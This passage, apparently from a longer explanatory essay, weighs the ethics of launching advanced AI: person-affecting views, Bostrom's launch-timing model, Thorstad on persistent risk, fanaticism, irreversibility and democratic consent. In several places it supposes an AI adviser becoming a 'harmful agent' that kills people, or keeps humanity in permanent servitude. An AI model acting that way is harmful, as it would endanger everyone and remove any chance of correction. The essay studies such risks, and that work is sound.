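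That is an impersonal judgement. On a person-affecting view, people who are never born lose nothing, so the second war is worse only by the extra 1% of deaths, and the adviser in the example is worth having. Critics reply that such a view, applied strictly, implies that nothing is lost if everyone becomes infertile and then lives out a happy life. Defenders of the view doubt that creating more happy people helps anyone.

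Bostrom's 2013 estimate takes an impersonal view, whereas his paper on timing takes a person-affecting view, counting only existing people. In the online discussion of that paper, he wrote that he would not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He treats it as one group in a "moral parliament", an imagined assembly in which each plausible moral theory has some votes.

The result depends heavily on how the theories are combined. If the impersonal view had a weight of only 1% and the numbers were averaged, the expected loss from extinction would still be 100 billion lives, and the other view would have no influence. In a parliament, a theory with 1% of the votes cannot outvote the rest just because the stakes are higher under that theory.

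### Adjustments within the person-affecting view

Even if we count only people alive now, the best date to launch a superintelligent system depends on how we value a year of life. The table shows one case from Bostrom, in which the system starts with a 50% risk of killing everyone and safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year. The last column is calculated from the waiting times.

| What counts | Best wait | Risk at launch |
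|---|---|---|
| Every year of life equally | 9.4 years | 19% |
| Later years discounted by 3% a year | 11.3 years | 15% |
| The same discount, with life twice as good after launch | 6.7 years | 25% |
| The same discount and better life, with risk aversion | 8.4 years | 21% |

Discounting gives less weight to benefits that come later. At 3% a year, a year of life a century from now counts for about a twentieth as much as one today. Discounting therefore favours waiting, because the centuries of life that a successful launch might add lose most of their value, while an early death remains almost as bad as before.

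Impatience shortens the wait if life after the launch would be much better, because waiting postpones the improvement. By Bostrom's formula, discounting adds about two years to the wait if life gets no better, but takes off two and a half if it becomes twice as good. Without discounting, doubling the quality of life shortens the wait only from 9.4 years to 9.2.

Many philosophers reject discounting future people's welfare merely because it comes later. At a discount rate of 3% a year, an endless future with today's population would be worth only about 33 years of the present, so the choice of rate could settle the question regardless of the evidence about AI.

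Risk aversion over lifespans means that each added year matters less than the one before. Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them at once, although it leaves their life expectancy unchanged. Bostrom uses a standard formula in which the value of a life of *L* years is proportional to

*L^(1 − γ)*

A higher γ means more risk aversion, and Bostrom uses a value of 0.26, taken from research in health economics. A life of 1,400 years is then worth about 14 lives of 40 years, instead of the 35 it would be worth without risk aversion. In a simple choice between launching now and never launching, where a successful launch guarantees 1,400 years of life and never launching guarantees 40, the highest acceptable risk falls from 97% to 93%. With γ at 0.8 it would fall to 51%. Bostrom's conclusion that risk aversion changes little therefore depends on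 his low value of γ.

Giving priority to the worse off usually favours an earlier launch. People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose, and some will die during a long wait. Bostrom gives no number for this effect, and its direction depends on who counts as badly off. The case for haste is stronger if people with few years left are worse off, but if a life is "full" at about 70, the young have the most to lose and the best wait is much longer.

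Bostrom rejects the idea of a full life because he thinks its supporters confuse old age with the illness and loneliness that often accompany it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

An AI adviser that makes war less likely but cannot slow ageing does little for a dying person. It helps young people most, because they would lose the most years of life in a war, but they would also lose the most if the adviser became a harmful agent. Giving priority to the old and sick is therefore a poor reason to introduce AI crisis advice quickly.

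### Gambling with a population

The mathematician Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom's results depend mostly on his choice of whom to count. He thinks Bostrom cannot avoid responsibility for the results by saying they follow from one moral view, because Bostrom chose to publish that analysis first and leave the impersonal one for later.

Häggström also objects that the models measure people's welfare and largely ignore what people want. He doubts that an average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. Many people also want humanity to continue after they die. Bostrom considers concern for others but expects its effects to roughly cancel out, because grandparents may want a delay for their grandchildren's sake and young people may want an earlier launch for their grandparents' sake. Häggström points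 out that this covers only concern for people already alive.

A forum critic gave a starker example. Bostrom says in a footnote that the risk figure can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies, so it could describe a launch that would certainly kill 97% of people and give the other 3% a life of 1,400 years. If nobody knows who will survive, each person's life expectancy rises from 40 years to 42, the same as in a gamble with a 97% chance that everyone dies. Most people would find the certain deaths of 97% monstrous. But anyone who cares about future generations should think the gamble is even worse, because it would probably leave no survivors to have descendants.

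Bostrom replied that his simplest model shows when a launch raises life expectancy, not when it is acceptable. He added that deliberately killing part of the population may differ morally from allowing a technology to develop, and that the version with certain deaths produces very unequal outcomes. Both distinctions are reasonable, but they rely on moral considerations that the model leaves out. A high risk threshold in the model therefore cannot show that it is acceptable for anyone to impose the risk.

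Other critics in the discussion of Bostrom's paper noted that it leaves out outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude under whoever controls the AI. Some asked why medical research could not extend life without the risks of AI, and Bostrom replied that longevity medicine had progressed slowly so far.

### If the world stays dangerous

Future people make extinction look far worse only if they are likely to live. *High risk, low reward* contains a simple model of how likely that is. If humanity faces the same extinction risk *r* every year, the expected number of years still to come is

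*(1 − r) ÷ r*

At 1% a year, that is 99 years. In the opening example, a 0.1% chance of extinction would then mean an expected loss of 0.1% of about a century for 8 billion people, or 800 million years of life. The 1% chance of war would mean an expected loss of about 300 million years of life, if each victim lost about 30 years and the population soon recovered. The extinction risk is still worse, but less than three times as bad, instead of a million times.

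In this model, removing all of this year's risk adds exactly one year to humanity's expected future, whether the annual risk is 1% or 20%. A higher risk means there is more danger to remove, but it also makes humanity less likely to survive later years, and the two effects cancel. At a 1% annual risk, even an adviser that cut the risk by a tenth in every future year would raise the expected future only from 99 years to 110.

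Thorstad applies the same reasoning to spending on biosecurity. An earlier study considered a $250 billion programme that would reduce the risk of biological extinction by 1%. Under one of its models, the programme would cost between $31 and $1,600 per year of life saved. If other dangers bring humanity's total extinction risk to 20% a century, the cost rises to between $12,500 and $625,000, because people saved from a virus may die in the next catastrophe. If the total risk is only 1% a century, the cost hardly changes.

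One reply is what Thorstad calls the "time of perils" hypothesis, that risk is high now but will become very low if humanity survives the next few centuries. The table shows the value, in centuries of human life, of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%.

| Risk per century once the danger has passed | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
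| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 27 | 0.1 |

Reducing risk today is very valuable only if the danger ends soon and the later risk is very low. Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20% chance of death every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. The first has good reason to spend heavily on protection because a long life may follow, while the second will almost certainly die within the year whatever happens today.

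Thorstad doubts that the danger will end soon. He argues that economic growth and better institutions are unlikely to reduce risk enough, and that future technology may be more destructive than today's. But he leaves aside the possibility that AI itself could end the danger, as supporters of an aligned superintelligence hope. His argument is therefore stronger against grand claims for ordinary advisory tools, which would leave most of the danger in place.

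The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, replies that even a modest chance of lasting safety is enough to keep the value of preventing extinction very high. Suppose there is a 10% chance that lasting safety is possible and, if it is, a 10% chance that humanity would reach it after surviving the present danger. The value of preventing extinction then falls by a factor of 100, so the expected loss in the opening example drops from 10 trillion lives to 100 billion, which is still 10,000 times the toll of the war.

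This shows why an average risk can be misleading. If there is a 99% chance that the world stays dangerous and a 1% chance that it becomes safe for a billion years, nearly all the expected future comes from the 1% chance. However, a reader of the post pointed out that the argument for reducing extinction risk then also assumes that some technology or arrangement could make humanity almost perfectly safe.

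The length of humanity's future matters less when an adviser both reduces and adds to the risk of extinction. If the adviser removes a 0.2% chance of extinction this year and adds a 0.1% chance, it is worth having whether the future would last a century or a billion years, because that length multiplies both figures. The length decides the result only when people compare extinction with a smaller harm, such as a war that humanity would survive, or with a benefit such as medicine.

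### Tiny chances of vast harm

If the future could hold enough people, almost any chance of affecting it outweighs everything else. Bentham's Bulldog takes an estimate of 10⁵² future people and gives it a 0.01% chance of being right. Reducing the risk of extinction by one part in 10²⁰ would then save 10²⁸ expected lives.

A small office could face the same problem. Suppose a health ministry expects an AI adviser to save 10,000 people from epidemics, but an official suggests that buying it would encourage the AI industry and raise the risk of extinction by one in ten billion. With 10¹⁶ future lives at stake, that is an expected loss of a million lives, so the ministry should refuse. Another official replies that the purchase would encourage safer AI and reduce the risk by one in five billion. That is an expected gain of two million lives, so the ministry should buy it after all. Nobody could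 measure either effect, yet both are so much larger than the 10,000 lives that they decide the matter, whatever the ministry knows about epidemics.

One response is to accept the arithmetic and conclude that a tiny chance of a large enough gain is better than any certain but modest one. Philosophers call this view fanaticism, and Bentham's Bulldog is willing to accept it. The view is consistent, but it gives the most influence to the least reliable numbers.

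Another response is to assume that claims become less probable as their stakes rise, so that a claim about 10⁵² lives is much less likely to be true than one about a thousand. Ordinary experience supports this, since offers of enormous rewards are usually false. Bentham's Bulldog objects that the probability would have to fall at least as fast as the stakes rise, and that even a small doubt about such a rule would make the vast numbers dominate the expected value again.

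A third answer is to ignore probabilities below some limit, such as one in a million. People ignore small risks this way when they cross streets, but the rule fails when many small risks add up. If 10,000 laboratories each created a one in two million risk of extinction, each could ignore its own risk, although the total would be about 0.5%.

People could instead put a ceiling on how much any outcome counts. If the ceiling is equivalent to a trillion lives, a one in 10²⁰ chance of preventing extinction is worth almost nothing, however many people could live in the future. But when an outcome is already close to the ceiling, saving a vast number of additional people would hardly matter.

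In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) calculates that a one in a million chance of killing 8 billion people gives 8,000 expected deaths. He thinks this deserves very serious weight, but he would not forbid an action on that calculation alone. He also considers arguments about the distant future an impractical detour, because he puts the present danger from AI at more than 10%.

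Many expert estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe are around 1% or higher, and ordinary reasoning about risk is enough to justify taking a 1% chance of extinction seriously. But if that risk is divided among thousands of separate decisions, each decision's share becomes too small to discuss usefully. For a single ministry, it is probably better to ask what would happen if every similar institution made the same choice, because the combined probability is large enough to discuss.

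### Harm that nobody can undo

Expected values are a good guide to repeated choices whose losses people can survive. An insurer that loses money on one policy can recover it on others, and a government can repair the grid after a blackout and learn from the mistake. After extinction, no later success could make up for the loss, and nobody would be left to learn from it.

That is a reason to limit the total risk of unrecoverable harm instead of judging each decision separately. Häggström discusses the "Faust parameter", computer scientist Scott Aaronson's term for the highest chance of extinction that a person would accept from AI. Aaronson put his own at 2%. If companies accepted a 2% risk with each new model, the chance of extinction would pass 50% after 35 releases. To keep the total near 2%, each of the 35 could carry a risk of only about 0.06%. A fixed limit is less important for recoverable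 harms, since developers can change the rules after the first accident.

Whether humanity can recover from a catastrophe depends on more than how many people it kills. Survivors of a nuclear war could rebuild, but a harmful agent might kill far fewer people, stay in control and prevent any recovery. Permanent servitude would belong in the same category as extinction because humanity could not recover from either.

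Irreversibility usually favours delay, because a government that refuses an AI adviser this year can accept it next year. But delay can also do permanent damage. People could die in a war that the adviser would have prevented. A temporary ban on advanced AI could also become permanent, which would be an unrecoverable loss if safe AI was humanity's best route to a good future. A ban is still easier to reverse than extinction, since the people living under it can repeal it.

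### Who may accept the risk for others

Häggström imagines a taxi driver who asks the passengers whether to jump an opening drawbridge, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. The passengers would refuse. Unlike the driver, AI companies have not asked the people whose lives they may be risking.

Physicists on the Manhattan Project faced such a decision when they considered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. They thought it very unlikely and went ahead with the first test in July 1945. A 1946 report on the question still called further work "highly desirable".

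Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, replies that people constantly impose risks on others without permission, for instance by driving to work or passing on the flu. He concludes that risking other people's lives cannot be wrong in itself, and that we have to go back to comparing the sizes of the risks. He is right that a ban on all imposed risk would be absurd. But drivers accept similar risks from one another, their victims' families can seek compensation, and voters can change the speed limit after a bad year, none of which is possible after extinction.

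Individual consent, as in medicine, would not work here, since one person's refusal could stop any project that affects everyone. Häggström therefore asks for democratic consent, given by informed voters in elections where the risks of AI are a central issue. In *Full speed ahead!*, he suggests that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom replied to the forum critics that a calculation like his can inform the decision regardless of who should make it, and that the actual decision will probably not come from an ideal process. His reply defends making the calculation, but it does not give any company or government the right to act on it for everyone else.

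Refusing an AI adviser also imposes a risk without consent, because the people who would die in a preventable war have not agreed to that danger. A health ministry's decision whether to use an outbreak forecast mostly affects citizens who can replace the government. But a developer that releases a system capable of causing extinction endangers people in every country and future generations who cannot vote, and no existing institution can consent for all of them.
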